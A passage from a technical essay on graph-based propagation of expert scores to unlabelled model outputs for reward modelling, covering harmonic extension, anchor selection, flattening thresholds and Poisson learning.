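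There is some evidence that pure averaging describes real people fairly well. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents*, studied Twitter users who discussed Brexit or the French Gilets Jaunes protests. They trained a neural network to estimate opinions from tweets, and treated users with very extreme opinions as "stubborn agents", people whose opinions stay fixed. They then computed everyone else's opinion by averaging over the follower network. The correlation with the opinions estimated from tweets was 0.78 in both networks, although stubborn users made up only 4.9% of the Gilets Jaunes network. (In the Brexit network they made up 22.6%.)

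This supports averaging as a way to predict opinions, but it doesn't show that people influence one another as the model assumes, because people also choose to follow those who already agree with them. And a correlation can be high even when the predicted scores are all too low or too close together.

### Choosing anchors before anyone has scored them

The error formula uses the true scores, which nobody knows in advance. The Gaussian field, the probability model behind Zhu and colleagues' method, replaces them with an assumption about how scores typically vary. It gives each possible list of scores a probability density proportional to exp(−E(f)/2σ²), where E is the Dirichlet energy and σ sets the overall size of the differences between neighbours. Once the anchors' scores are known, the free scores have a normal distribution whose mean is the harmonic extension and whose covariance matrix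 is σ² L_uu^(-1).

That matrix gives the uncertainty of each free score and how much errors in different scores vary together. It depends on where the anchors are but not on their scores, so developers can compare possible anchors before asking the experts to score anything. In the six-node graph, the variances at nodes 1 to 4 are 5/8, 1, 5/8 and 2, in units of σ². These numbers are also the resistances between each node and the anchors in the circuit picture.

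Ji and Han (2012), in *A Variance Minimization Criterion to Active Learning on Graphs*, proposed labelling the nodes that leave the smallest total variance. If the model is right, this also minimises the expected sum of squared errors, a natural goal for graded scores. Choosing the best set of many nodes is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The usual alternative is a greedy procedure that repeatedly adds the anchor that reduces the variance most, recomputing after each addition.

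*Submodularity in Batch Active Learning and Survey Problems on Gaussian Random Fields* (Ma, Garnett and Schneider, 2012) proves that this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible reduction in total variance. The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that an anchor reduces the variance less when there are already more anchors. If some outputs cost more to judge than others, the paper's version of the procedure can compare reductions per unit of cost. Developers can also count only the variance of a chosen set of outputs, such as those that matter most for training.

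Other measures of uncertainty lead to different choices of anchor. The table shows the results after the experts score one more answer in the six-node graph, with variances in units of σ². The last column is the new anchor's average influence on the other three free nodes.

| New anchor | Total variance | Largest variance | Variance of the sum of scores | Longest hitting time | Average influence |
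|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 2.00 | 11.0 | 8 | – |
| 1 or 3 | 2.60 | 1.60 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.33 |

Anchoring node 4, the dead end, most reduces the total variance and the largest variance. Anchoring node 2, which has an edge to every other free node, most reduces the variance of the sum and the longest hitting time. Nodes 1 and 3 have the most influence. All of these results come from the same graph and probability model, so the best anchor depends on what the scores are for.

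Minimizing the largest variance makes sense when every score has to be reliable. *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) adopts this goal for regression, where labels are numbers, and approximates it by repeatedly buying the label of the item with the most uncertain prediction. Here that item would be node 4.

The variance of the sum matters when the goal is to estimate average quality, as in a survey. It matters less for training with Group Relative Policy Optimization, because an error shared by all the scores cancels out. If all six answers form one group, the total variance after subtracting the average is 1.42 with node 2 as the new anchor and 1.00 with node 4. Node 4 is therefore the better choice for this training, if the Gaussian field is an accurate model.

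An older approach does use the scores collected so far. Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani proposed it in 2003 for items labelled 0 or 1, treating each harmonic score as the probability that the label is 1. For each candidate, their procedure recomputes all the scores twice, once with the expert's answer set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and estimates how many items the resulting classifier would get wrong each time. It averages the two estimates, weighted by the current probability of each answer, and selects the candidate with the lowest expected number of mistakes. In the six-node graph, the expected number is 0.5 after labelling node 1, 2 or 3 and 1.0 after labelling node 4, the dead end, which therefore ranks last.

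That procedure can be badly overconfident. If all the anchors have label 0, every free score is 0, the estimated number of mistakes is zero, and no further label appears useful. The procedure also treats scores as probabilities, which is wrong for graded outputs. With graded scores and squared error, the expected risk under the Gaussian field is the total variance, so the approach reduces to Ji and Han's.

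Since the variances don't depend on the anchors' scores, minimising them mostly spreads anchors evenly over the data, as *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) points out. (Here "Dirichlet" refers to a probability distribution, not the Dirichlet problem.) This is a reasonable way to begin, but it later wastes the information in the scores. Suppose the extension predicts 0.5 for answer 2 and the experts give it 0.9. This suggests that the predictions for nearby answers may also be far off, but it can affect the calculated variances only by increasing σ, which raises the uncertainty everywhere by the same factor. Developers who want to search near such surprises need a separate procedure.

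The variance methods also take a lot of memory and computation. *Poisson Reweighted Laplacian Uncertainty Sampling for Graph-based Active Learning* (2022) notes that they have to store a full covariance matrix and update it after each choice. That matrix comes from the same inverse that makes exact solutions impractical on large graphs.

### Influence is a different goal

Research on opinion dynamics has a similar placement problem with a different aim. Hunter and Zaman ask where to put stubborn agents to shift a population's opinions as far as possible. Each agent is a new member of the network, placed by getting chosen people to follow it. They prove that a greedy choice of followers comes within the same factor, 1 − 1/e, of the highest achievable mean opinion. Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues, in *Targeting Influence in a Harmonic Opinion Model*, prove a matching guarantee for converting existing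 members, and they note that the problem resembles choosing data for experts to label.

The mathematics is similar, but the best positions can be quite different. One of Hunter and Zaman's examples is a line of 50 people between a stubborn agent at 0 and another at 1. To raise the mean opinion, the greedy procedure attaches a new agent with opinion 1 to nine people near the agent at 0, because their opinions have the furthest to move. This raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.988. If the goal is instead to estimate the scores along the same line, the best place for one new anchor is the middle, where it halves the total variance and cuts the longest hitting time from 650 steps to 169.

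Well-connected nodes aren't always the most influential either. Boyd and colleagues observe that converting a popular person achieves little if most of that person's contacts already agree. In a network of 34 karate-club members, Boudourides found a correlation of 0.98 between the number of connections and one measure of influence, but much of that correlation follows from how the measure is defined, since it adds up a person's influence on direct contacts only.

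In a reward model, an influential anchor is useful only if its score is typical of the outputs it affects. Answer 2 above was influential but atypical, so its score, though correct, made three other scores less accurate. Influential anchors are also attractive targets for an opponent who wants to move many scores at once.

A search for informative anchors could use a computational shortcut from Hunter and Zaman. By their formula, a greedy search over 100,000 people for 1,000 targets requires solving the averaging equations about 100 million times. They reduce this to about 700,000 by ranking everyone by influence once and then considering only the top 1,000. A shortlist of anchors would have to be long enough not to leave out whole regions of the graph.

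### Centres, outliers or one per cluster

The dead end and the hub in the six-node graph illustrate a general contrast. Ma, Garnett and Schneider compare minimising the total variance with minimising the variance of the sum in *Σ-Optimality for Active Learning on Gaussian Random Fields*. On a small network of co-authors, both methods choose the same central node first. After that, minimising the total variance selects outliers, while minimising the variance of the sum selects the centres of clusters, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest.

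The six-node figures show why. Anchoring node 4 removes 2.75 units of variance, but 2 of those are node 4's own and only 0.75 come from the other three nodes. Anchoring node 2 removes less in total, 2.5 units, but 1.5 of those come from the other three nodes. Anchoring an outlier mostly settles its own score. When experts can judge only a few hundred outputs out of a million, they need anchors that improve many other scores.

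Minimising the variance of the sum gave better classifications in Ma and colleagues' tests, including those where they generated the labels from a version of the Gaussian field. They could not explain the result theoretically. The result supports central anchors, but only for classification, where a score has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Total variance is the better match for graded scores if the graph is accurate, and nobody has shown that the advantage of central anchors extends to that case.

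Placing one anchor in each cluster is a compromise between covering the whole graph and choosing typical outputs. Its appeal is that it shortens hitting times. Suppose ten outputs have an edge of weight 1 between every pair, and a single edge of weight 1 connects one of them to an outside anchor. A walk from any of the other nine takes 100 steps on average to reach the anchor. If one of the ten becomes an anchor, a walk from any of the rest takes at most about nine steps on average. With local departures of up to 0.01, the limit on the error then falls from 1, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1, to about 0.09.

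Guillory and Bilmes, in *Label Selection on Graphs*, tested this kind of placement on six classification benchmarks. They used the program METIS to divide each graph into as many clusters as there were labels, then revealed the true label of one random item per cluster and assigned it to the rest of the cluster. For comparison, they labelled random items and spread the labels by label propagation. The table gives the percentage of items misclassified.

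| Data set | 10 labels, random | 10 labels, one per cluster | 100 labels, random | 100 labels, one per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit1 | 20.9 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Text | 45.9 | 34.8 | 26.8 | 32.6 |
| BCI | 50.1 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 45.4 |
| USPS | 15.9 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| g241c | 47.3 | 29.2 | 42.9 | 37.5 |
| g241d | 48.5 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 36.0 |

With ten labels, placing one in each cluster gave lower error on every set, though the difference on BCI was negligible. With 100 labels, it gave lower error on three sets and higher error on three, including the text set. Random placement tends to cover the main clusters once there are enough labels, so careful placement matters most when trusted scores are scarcest. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of placement, however, because the two methods also fill in missing labels differently. The cluster method copies one label across a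 whole cluster, which is cruder than the other method's averaging. Cluster placement followed by harmonic extension might therefore do better with 100 labels than these figures suggest.

Guillory and Bilmes also tried choosing anchors to minimise a worst-case bound on the number of errors. The bound is large if many unlabelled nodes are only weakly connected to the labelled ones. With ten labels, this method was wrong about half the time on five of the six sets. Its choices were close to random on most sets, but on USPS they seemed to concentrate on small groups of outliers. Guillory and Bilmes concluded that methods so sensitive to outliers are impractical on graphs built from real data.

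When a reward model has very few trusted scores, it is sensible to score a typical output from each cluster first, and outliers only after the main clusters have anchors. Some of the trusted scores should still go to outputs that the experts expect to be extremely good or bad, because none of these placement methods selects for extremes of quality.

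## How many anchors does a growing set of outputs need?

A handful of trusted scores may not be enough for a large set of outputs. With one anchor in each connected piece of the graph, the uniqueness theorem guarantees that the other scores have definite values, but those values can be almost identical. Flores Rios, Calder and Lerman (2019), in *Algorithms for ℓp-based Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, show this with 100,000 free points in a square and two anchors. The harmonic scores form a nearly level surface with a narrow spike at each anchor, where the surface meets the fixed score.

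Adding anchors helps, but slowly. Calder and colleagues placed 10, 100 and then 1,000 anchors among 100,000 points in a square, with true scores that varied smoothly across it. With 1,000 anchors, the surface of estimated scores was no longer level, but it still had spikes, where an anchor's closest neighbours received scores clearly different from its own. In a reward model, a spike would mean that a near copy of an answer the experts rated excellent gets a middling score.

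### Why spikes cost so little energy

In 2009, Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, asked what happens to the harmonic extension when the number of anchors stays fixed and the number of free nodes grows without limit. Their nodes are random points in d-dimensional space with density p(x), and the edge weights fall off quickly with distance. As the points multiply and the edges get shorter, the Dirichlet energy, suitably rescaled, approaches an integral:

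J(f) = ∫ |∇f(x)|² p(x)² dx

Here |∇f(x)| is the steepness of the scores at x. The harmonic extension has the least energy of all assignments that match the anchors, so if one of them has almost no energy, the harmonic scores must be nearly constant almost everywhere.

Such assignments are easy to construct in more than two dimensions. Put an anchor with score 0 at the origin and an anchor with score 1 one unit away, and let

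f(x) = min(|x|/δ, 1)

These scores rise from 0 to 1 within a distance δ of the first anchor and equal 1 everywhere else. They match both anchors but say nothing about the points in between. Their steepness is 1/δ inside a ball of radius δ and zero outside it. The ball's volume is V_d δ^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so if p_max is the highest density, then

J(f) ≤ p_max² · V_d δ^d · (1/δ²) = p_max² V_d δ^(d−2)

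For d above 2, the spike's energy shrinks to zero as the spike narrows. With p_max set to 1, a spike of radius 0.1 has an energy of at most 0.42 in three dimensions and less than a ten-millionth in ten dimensions. Each anchor can have its own spike, so the argument works for any fixed number of anchors.

The result is different in one dimension, where the ball is an interval of length 2δ and the spike's energy is proportional to 1/δ, so narrower spikes have more energy. The lowest-energy scores spread the change over the whole distance between two anchors. They lie on a straight line between the two anchors' scores if the density is uniform, and otherwise change fastest where points are scarce, which suits data with gaps between groups. The random walk gives the same result, because a walk with short steps along a line cannot pass an anchor without hitting it, whereas a walk in a plane can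 go around it.

Two dimensions are the borderline case. Narrowing the straight-sided spike leaves its energy unchanged, so Nadler and his co-authors use a logarithmic spike, whose energy is at most 4π p_max² / log((1+δ)/δ), where δ again sets the width. This bound also tends to zero as δ shrinks, but very slowly. With p_max equal to 1, it is 2.7 for δ = 0.01 and still 0.9 for δ = 0.000001. Flattening should therefore be much milder in a plane than in the higher-dimensional spaces that describe text.

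Even so, the effect is easy to produce in a plane. Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two round, bell-shaped clouds whose centres were four standard deviations apart. They anchored two points in each cloud, labelling them −1 in one cloud and +1 in the other. When they solved the equations directly, nearly every free score was close to zero, and classifying the points by the sign of the score gave an error of 45%, hardly better than guessing. Repeated averaging from a start of zero gave an error of 17.1% after 1,000 rounds. The scores had not yet converged, although the remaining discrepancies in the averaging equations were only about 0.0002, so the lower error came from stopping early and was not a success for harmonic extension.

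A second simulation used 20 dimensions and one anchor per cloud. For each number of free points, the researchers used the true labels to pick the edge length with the lowest error. Even with this advantage, as they added points, the mean squared error rose towards 1, which is the error of a constant score of 0 when the labels are −1 and +1.

The order of the scores remained more useful than their values. When the best possible threshold replaced zero, classification in 20 dimensions improved slightly as the scores flattened. Nadler and colleagues had no explanation for this improvement and described the flat scores as unsuitable for regression.

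Group Relative Policy Optimization divides by a group's standard deviation, which stretches nearly equal scores apart but also magnifies any errors in the small differences, including those left by an unfinished calculation. An anchor in the group causes another problem. If three free answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and the anchor scores 1, the mean is about 0.63. All three free answers fall below it, so training discourages them almost equally, however much they differ in quality.

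### Why the starting point stops mattering

The scores are flat when each anchor has the same influence on every free node. This happens when anchors are so rare that a random walk wanders for a long time before stopping. After enough steps, the chance of finding it at any particular node depends only on that node's total edge weight, and no longer on where the walk began. Each anchor's influence is then roughly its share of the anchors' combined edge weight. Calder and colleagues give the resulting approximation for every free node i:

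f(i) ≈ Σₐ d(a) f(a) / Σₐ d(a)

Suppose a poor answer with its score fixed at 0 resembles many other outputs and has a total edge weight of 30, while an excellent but unusual answer with its score fixed at 1 has a total edge weight of 10. Every free output then scores about 0.25, whether it is brilliant or useless, because the score reflects how common each kind of answer is.

The walk can lose its dependence on the starting point in graphs of quite modest size. Von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, prove that in many large graphs the expected number of steps from node i to node a is approximately

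(sum of all nodes' total weights) / d(a)

This expression does not depend on the starting node i. If a million nodes have equal total weight, a walk takes about a million steps to reach a particular anchor, whether it starts nearby or far away. In the paper's simulations, about 1,000 nodes were often enough to make the approximation very close, and the effect was stronger for high-dimensional data.

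This result also weakens the case for some methods of placing anchors. In the Gaussian field, the variance of a free score is a resistance. With a single anchor a, the resistance for node i in such a graph approaches 1/d(i) + 1/d(a). The variance then depends on the two nodes' weights, d(i) and d(a), and contains almost no information about clusters.

The proof requires that the graph have no severe bottleneck and that each node's number of neighbours grow, at least slowly, with the size of the graph. Graphs with few edges keep more information, and *Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) shows that travel times in them still reflect where the nodes lie. Making the edges one-way does not solve the problem. *From random walks to distances on unweighted graphs* (2015) proves that expected travel times lose their dependence on the start whenever the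 walk approaches a diffusion, a continuous random motion, in two or more dimensions. This includes walks on directed graphs that link each item to its nearest neighbours.

A thinly populated region between two clusters is not necessarily a severe bottleneck. Nadler and colleagues compare the time a random walk takes to leave its cluster with the time it takes to reach an anchor there. As the number of points grows and the edges shorten, the time to leave approaches a finite value, on the time scale of the limiting diffusion, while the time to reach an anchor grows without limit. The walk therefore crosses between the clusters many times before it stops, and the anchors in both clusters end up with the same influence everywhere.

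### The label-rate threshold

The number of anchors therefore has to grow with the number of outputs. For graphs that connect random points within a distance of about ε, Calder and colleagues found that the fraction of labeled points, β, must be far above ε².

The distance ε/√β mentioned earlier follows from the random walk. If the anchors are a random fraction β of the nodes, each step has roughly a β chance of landing on one, so a walk lasts about 1/β steps. Each step covers a distance of about ε in a random direction. Steps in different directions partly cancel, so k steps take the walk about ε√k from its start. Setting k = 1/β gives ε/√β.

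If the whole data set is about one unit wide, the walk stays near its starting point only when ε/√β is far below 1, so the label rate β must be far above ε². With ε = 0.05, for example, β must be well above 0.0025, or one labeled output in 400.

Calder and Drenska (2024), in *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian*, reach the same threshold by comparing energies. Each of the n nodes has about nε^d neighbours. Smooth scores differ by about ε across an edge, so their energy is about

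n · nε^d · ε² = n² ε^(d+2)

If the scores are constant except for spikes at the m anchors, they differ only across edges that touch an anchor, so their energy is about m · nε^d. The smooth scores have less energy than this only if m is far above nε². Dividing by n gives the condition on β.

This calculation also shows why a fixed number of anchors eventually fails. The graph is connected only if nε^d is well above log n. In two or more dimensions, with ε below 1, nε² is at least as large as nε^d, so m must be far above log n, which grows without limit. In one dimension, if the radius shrinks fast enough, nε² can stay small while the graph remains connected. If the radius stays the same, a fixed number of anchors eventually fails in one dimension too. Nadler and colleagues kept the edge length at 0.4 in a one-dimensional example with two anchors. The scores were reasonable with 50 points,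 but by 3,500 they were flat except for sharp spikes.

Calder and colleagues prove that flattening occurs when β is far below ε², as long as the radius isn't too small. Their simulations in two and three dimensions agree with the threshold. When they set β equal to ε², the scores did not converge to the right ones as the graph grew. For β equal to ε, the argument above predicts an error proportional to √ε. The measured error shrank roughly as ε^0.52 in two dimensions and ε^0.39 in three.

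The experts have to score about as many outputs as before even if all the anchors are at the edge of the data. If a fraction β of the points in a border strip of width w are anchors, βw must be much larger than ε², and βw is roughly the fraction of all points that are anchors.

Flores Rios and his co-authors show that any suitable method of this general kind works once β is of order ε, which is about 5% of the outputs when ε = 0.05. Harmonic extension needs only about 0.25%, and some other rules need even fewer anchors. Flattening remains a standard concern in current research. In *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning on Hypergraphs*, Weihs, Bertozzi and Thorpe (2025) look for the conditions that prevent it when an edge can join more than two nodes.

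Scores can also be wrong without being flat. Calder and Drenska point out that most results of this type establish how a method behaves on large data sets but give little evidence of whether its predictions are right. A poor graph can still cause all its usual errors above the threshold.

### From the threshold to a number of anchors

Joining outputs only within a smaller radius ε lowers the threshold, but the proof limits how small ε can be. It requires nβε^d to be far above log n, as well as β to be far above ε². Up to a constant, nβε^d is the number of anchors in one neighbourhood. For a million outputs, log n is about 14, so the proof covers only graphs in which a typical output has well over a dozen anchors among its direct neighbours.

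Rearranging this second condition shows that ε² must be far above (log n / (nβ))^(2/d). Since β must be far above ε², it follows that

β ≫ (log n / (nβ))^(2/d)

where ≫ means "far above". Collecting the powers of β on one side gives

β ≫ (log n / n)^(2/(d+2))

Calder and colleagues expect a weaker condition to be enough, namely that β is far above ε² and the graph is connected. The smallest radius that keeps the graph connected is about (log n / n)^(1/d), which would give

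β ≫ (log n / n)^(2/d)

They could not prove this, because irregular gaps between the points strongly affect a walk when neighbourhoods are small. *Quantitative homogenization and large-scale regularity of Poisson point clouds* (2023) lends their expectation some support by proving that harmonic scores on sparse graphs of random points resemble smooth harmonic functions at large scales.

The following table gives the number of anchors each condition requires for a million outputs, if we set all the unknown constants to one and replace "far above" with "equal to".

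| Dimension d | Anchors under the proved condition | Anchors under the expected condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,700 | 14 |
| 5 | 41,000 | 11,400 |
| 10 | 155,000 | 107,000 |
| 20 | 362,000 | 327,000 |

These figures are only illustrative, since the true constants could change them a great deal, but they show how strongly the answer depends on dimension. Whether the weaker condition is sufficient matters a great deal in a plane but hardly at all in ten dimensions, where either condition requires the experts to score more than a tenth of the outputs. Even the expected condition would then put between one and two anchors in a typical neighbourhood. Most outputs would have a trusted score in their own neighbourhood, so passing scores along chains of edges would add little.

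The figures are also closer to minimums than to targets. At the threshold, a walk covers about the full width of the data before it stops. To cut that distance to a tenth, β must be 100 times ε². On the same assumptions, the proved condition then requires about 37,000 anchors in two dimensions. In ten dimensions, both conditions require more anchors than there are outputs.

More outputs require more anchors. Under the proved condition, going from one million outputs to ten million multiplies the number of anchors needed by about 3.4 in two dimensions and by 7 in ten. With 1,000 anchors, the condition allows about 88,000 outputs in two dimensions but only about 2,600 in ten. Nadler and colleagues object to this because extra unlabelled data ought to improve the results. With this method it can make them worse, and a developer who adds outputs to the graph without adding trusted scores may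 flatten the scores of the existing outputs.

The relevant dimension for text is probably much closer to ten or twenty than to two. This is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which similar items vary, and it can be much smaller than the number of values in an embedding. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), the language model GPT-2 wrote 3,000 variations of a medical text, a case that resembles many answers to one prompt. The estimated intrinsic dimension of their embeddings was around 20 at the higher settings for randomness, although each embedding had 768 values. For two newer models, the estimates ranged from 10 to 21 and from 4 to 32. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds a similar range, mostly 5 to 38, for the internal representations of various models.

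These estimates are rough, and *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) notes that they are sensitive to the choice of embedding. A measure of similarity that tracked only a few aspects of quality could have a much lower dimension and so need far fewer anchors. The threshold also assumes that the points fill a connected region. Real outputs may instead form tight groups, which can require a very different number of anchors.

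### When one anchor per cluster is enough

Suppose the outputs form two large clusters of equal size, each with one anchor. Every pair of outputs within a cluster shares an edge of weight 1. Each output also has c edges of weight 1 to outputs in the other cluster.

A walk from a free node mostly moves among the other free nodes in its cluster, which are all in nearly the same position. Only two kinds of step matter. One edge leads to the cluster's own anchor and c edges lead to the other cluster, so the walk meets the anchor before it crosses over with probability 1/(1+c). Let H be the influence of a node's own anchor. A walk that crosses over is in the mirror-image situation, and its chance of ending at the original anchor is 1 − H. Therefore

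H = 1/(1+c) + (c/(1+c)) (1 − H)

and solving for H gives

H = (1+c) / (1+2c)

The approximation ignores the very small chance that a crossing lands directly on the other anchor. With k anchors in each cluster, the same reasoning gives (k+c)/(k+2c), as long as the anchors are a small part of the cluster. If all the anchors score 0 in the first cluster and 1 in the second, the free outputs score 1 − H in the first and H in the second.

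| Cross-links per output, c | H with 1 anchor per cluster | H with 20 anchors per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one output in ten has a link) | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Cluster size does not appear in the formula, so if one output in ten has a cross-link, two anchors produce scores of about 0.08 and 0.92 whether there are thousands of outputs or millions. A walk here usually reaches the anchor in its own cluster before it leaves that cluster. Von Luxburg and colleagues exclude this kind of severe bottleneck from their result.

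The separation has to be extreme, though. In clusters of 1,000 outputs, a single cross-link per output means that only about 0.1% of a node's edges lead to the wrong cluster, yet this is enough to pull the scores from 0 and 1 to 0.33 and 0.67. The anchor is also only one neighbour among a thousand, so the walk is as likely to cross over as to reach it. The scores depend on how the number of cross-links compares with the number of anchors, and the many edges inside the cluster don't help keep them apart.

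Large clusters keep their advantage only if the number of cross-links per output stays the same as they grow. If 0.1% of an output's edges are cross-links whatever the cluster's size, an output has about one cross-link in a cluster of 1,000 and about 1,000 in a cluster of a million. Raising H to 0.95 takes about 18 anchors for each cross-link an output has, so the smaller cluster needs about 18 anchors and the larger one about 18,000. The required label rate is 1.8% in both cases, so the number of anchors again grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

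Calder and Drenska study a random version of this model, in which two outputs share an edge with probability r if they belong to the same cluster and q if they don't. They prove that harmonic extension very probably classifies every node correctly when βr/q is somewhat larger than the ratio of the larger cluster's size to the smaller's, where β is the fraction of nodes that are anchors. In their tests on 3,000 nodes, 20% of them anchors, an r/q of 2 was enough for perfect classification with equal clusters, well below the theorem's threshold of 5. With clusters of 2,000 and 1,000, r/q had to be about 10, close to the theorem's threshold. Outputs in the smaller cluster have more possible links to the other cluster and fewer anchors in their own, so walks from them are more likely to end at an anchor in the wrong cluster.

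Accurate graded scores require a much higher ratio than correct classification does. In the test with equal clusters, a ratio of 2 classifies every node correctly, but by the random-walk argument the expected scores are only about 0.45 and 0.55 for labels of 0 and 1. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would require a ratio of about 41, even with a fifth of the nodes as anchors.

The true scores must also follow the clusters. *Posterior Consistency of Semi-Supervised Regression on Graphs* (2020) proves that a related Bayesian method recovers real-valued quantities on well-clustered graphs, assuming those quantities agree with the clusters. Its authors do not expect such a result without an assumption like this. Two anchors can't reveal differences in quality inside a cluster, because all the free outputs there receive almost the same score.

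Some tasks come close to this favourable case. If similarity is measured mainly by the final result, answers to an arithmetic problem fall into one group per result, and all the answers in a group are equally right or wrong. One trusted score per group could then grade thousands of answers. Essays on a single topic are more likely to vary gradually and in many ways at once, so the figures for ten or twenty dimensions are a better guide for them.

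## Can another rule do better with very few anchors?

Nearly flat scores can still contain useful information. *Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) showed this on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. With one labelled image per digit, harmonic extension classified about 16% of the images correctly, not much better than guessing. Subtracting a constant from the scores for each digit raised accuracy to 85.9%.

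### What the subtraction repaired

Each image in this experiment has ten scores, one per digit. For the digit 3, the labelled 3 is an anchor with score 1, the other nine labelled images are anchors with score 0, and harmonic extension computes the scores of the unlabelled images. The other digits work the same way, and each image is assigned the digit with the highest score. With so few anchors, a digit's scores are almost constant across the unlabelled images, at roughly its labelled image's share of the anchors' combined edge weight.

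Suppose that constant is 0.12 for the digit 7 and 0.08 for the digit 3, and that images resembling the labelled 3 score an extra 0.01 for 3. These images score 0.09 for 3 and 0.12 for 7, so the classifier labels them as 7s. Subtracting each digit's constant leaves 0.01 for 3 and 0 for 7, so the classifier labels them correctly.

A graded output has only one score, so there are no competing columns with different constants. Subtracting a constant from every output's score doesn't change their order or the gaps between them, and Group Relative Policy Optimization already subtracts the group's mean. Most of the jump from 16% to 85.9% therefore doesn't carry over to grades. The experiment does show that the small differences in flat scores follow real similarities. But in a reward model, those differences must also be the right size, and subtracting a constant doesn't enlarge them.

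### Anchors as sources and sinks

The shifted scores are exactly the harmonic extension of shifted labels, and Calder and his co-authors asked why extending the wrong labels should work better. Their answer was Poisson learning, which no longer fixes the anchors' scores. If y(i) is the trusted score of anchor i and ȳ is the mean of all the trusted scores, the method finds scores u that satisfy

(Lu)(i) = y(i) − ȳ at every anchor, and (Lu)(i) = 0 at every free node

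In the circuit picture, an anchor with an above-average score feeds current into the graph, and one with a below-average score draws current out. The equations determine the scores only up to a constant, so the method also requires the average of u, weighted by each node's total edge weight, to be zero.

In the six-node graph, where the anchor scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, half a unit of current enters at B and leaves at A. Under harmonic extension, a voltage difference of 1 drove a current of 3/8, so half a unit requires a difference of 4/3. The Poisson scores are −2/3 at A, 2/3 at B, −1/6 at answer 1, 1/6 at answer 3, and 0 at answers 2 and 4.

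The method also has a random-walk interpretation, in which the walks start at the anchors instead of ending there. Each walk adds its anchor's score, minus the mean, to every node it visits. After many steps, a walk's position no longer depends on where it started and the walks' contributions cancel, so only the early steps affect the result. In the tests in *Poisson Learning*, the computation usually took between 100 and 500 rounds of updating, or about 8 seconds on a laptop once the graph was built.

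Bungert, Calder and colleagues (2024) prove in *Convergence rates for Poisson learning to a Poisson equation with measure data* that Poisson learning avoids flattening. As free nodes are added and the number of anchors stays fixed, the scores approach a limit that still depends on the labels. But the proved rate is slow. For general data, the bound on the average error shrinks roughly as ε^(1/(d+2)), where ε is the length scale of the edges and d is the dimension. In ten dimensions, halving the bound requires edges about 4,000 times shorter.

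Poisson scores are still harmonic at every free node, because Lu is zero there. They are the harmonic extension of the anchors' new values, so the method changes the anchors' scores but not the averaging rule. With only two anchors, all non-constant harmonic assignments are stretched, shifted or reversed copies of one another, and Poisson learning ranks the free outputs exactly as harmonic extension does. The rankings can differ only with three or more anchors.

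### Why Poisson scores are not grades

Poisson learning's scores have no natural scale. Calder and his co-authors show that giving the anchors' term more weight does not change any classification, because it multiplies all the scores by the same number. The lack of a scale is harmless for Group Relative Policy Optimization, but it matters when a developer wants an absolute grade, for example to reject every output below 0.4.

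Stretching and shifting the Poisson scores to match the trusted values of two anchors just gives the harmonic extension again, as flat as before. With more anchors, a stretch and a shift generally can't match them all. Fitting a line to them would squeeze the other scores together, because the anchors sit on sharp peaks. A better method would keep some trusted scores out of the equation and use them to fit a curve from Poisson scores to grades, but this leaves fewer anchors when there are already very few.

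A curve cannot correct every distortion. If the experts also give answer 3 in the six-node graph a score of 0.5, the mean stays at 0.5, so the new anchor is neither a source nor a sink and no Poisson score changes. With harmonic extension, the same score would lower answer 1 from 0.375 to 0.3 and answers 2 and 4 from 0.5 to 0.4. If the experts instead give answer 3 a score of 1, the same as B, B's Poisson score is still 1/3 higher than answer 3's, a gap of nearly a quarter of the whole range. Classification avoids the first problem because the mean can't equal 0 or 1 when both labels are present.

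Distance from an anchor also affects the score too much. For uniformly spread data in three or more dimensions, Bungert and his co-authors describe the limiting scores as a weighted sum of one term |x − z|^(2−d) per anchor z, plus smooth corrections. In ten dimensions, halving the distance to an anchor multiplies its term by 256. Suppose the mean trusted score is 0.5, one output lies near an anchor scored 0.6, and another lies near an anchor scored 1. Subtracting the mean gives sources of 0.1 and 0.5. If only the nearest anchor's term matters, the first output gets the higher score once it is about 18% closer to its anchor than the second is to its own. Poisson learning can therefore get even the order of graded outputs wrong.

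### Making spikes expensive

Several other methods keep the anchors' scores fixed and change the energy. Harmonic extension flattens because narrow spikes add almost no energy. Repeating the spike calculation for three other energies shows when narrow spikes add more.

| Method | Energy to minimise | Energy of a spike of width δ | Narrow spikes cost more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic extension | Σ w(i,j) (f(i) − f(j))² | δ^(d−2) | d < 2 |
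| p-Laplacian | Σ w(i,j) \|f(i) − f(j)\|^p | δ^(d−p) | p > d |
| Power s of the Laplacian | fᵀ L^s f | δ^(d−2s) | s > d/2 |
| Heavier weights near anchors, growing as distance^(−α) | the first energy with the new weights | δ^(d−2−α) | α > d − 2 |

**The p-Laplacian.** Raising the differences to a power p above 2 penalises large jumps more heavily. At a free node, the scores satisfy

Σⱼ w(i,j) |f(i) − f(j)|^(p−2) (f(j) − f(i)) = 0

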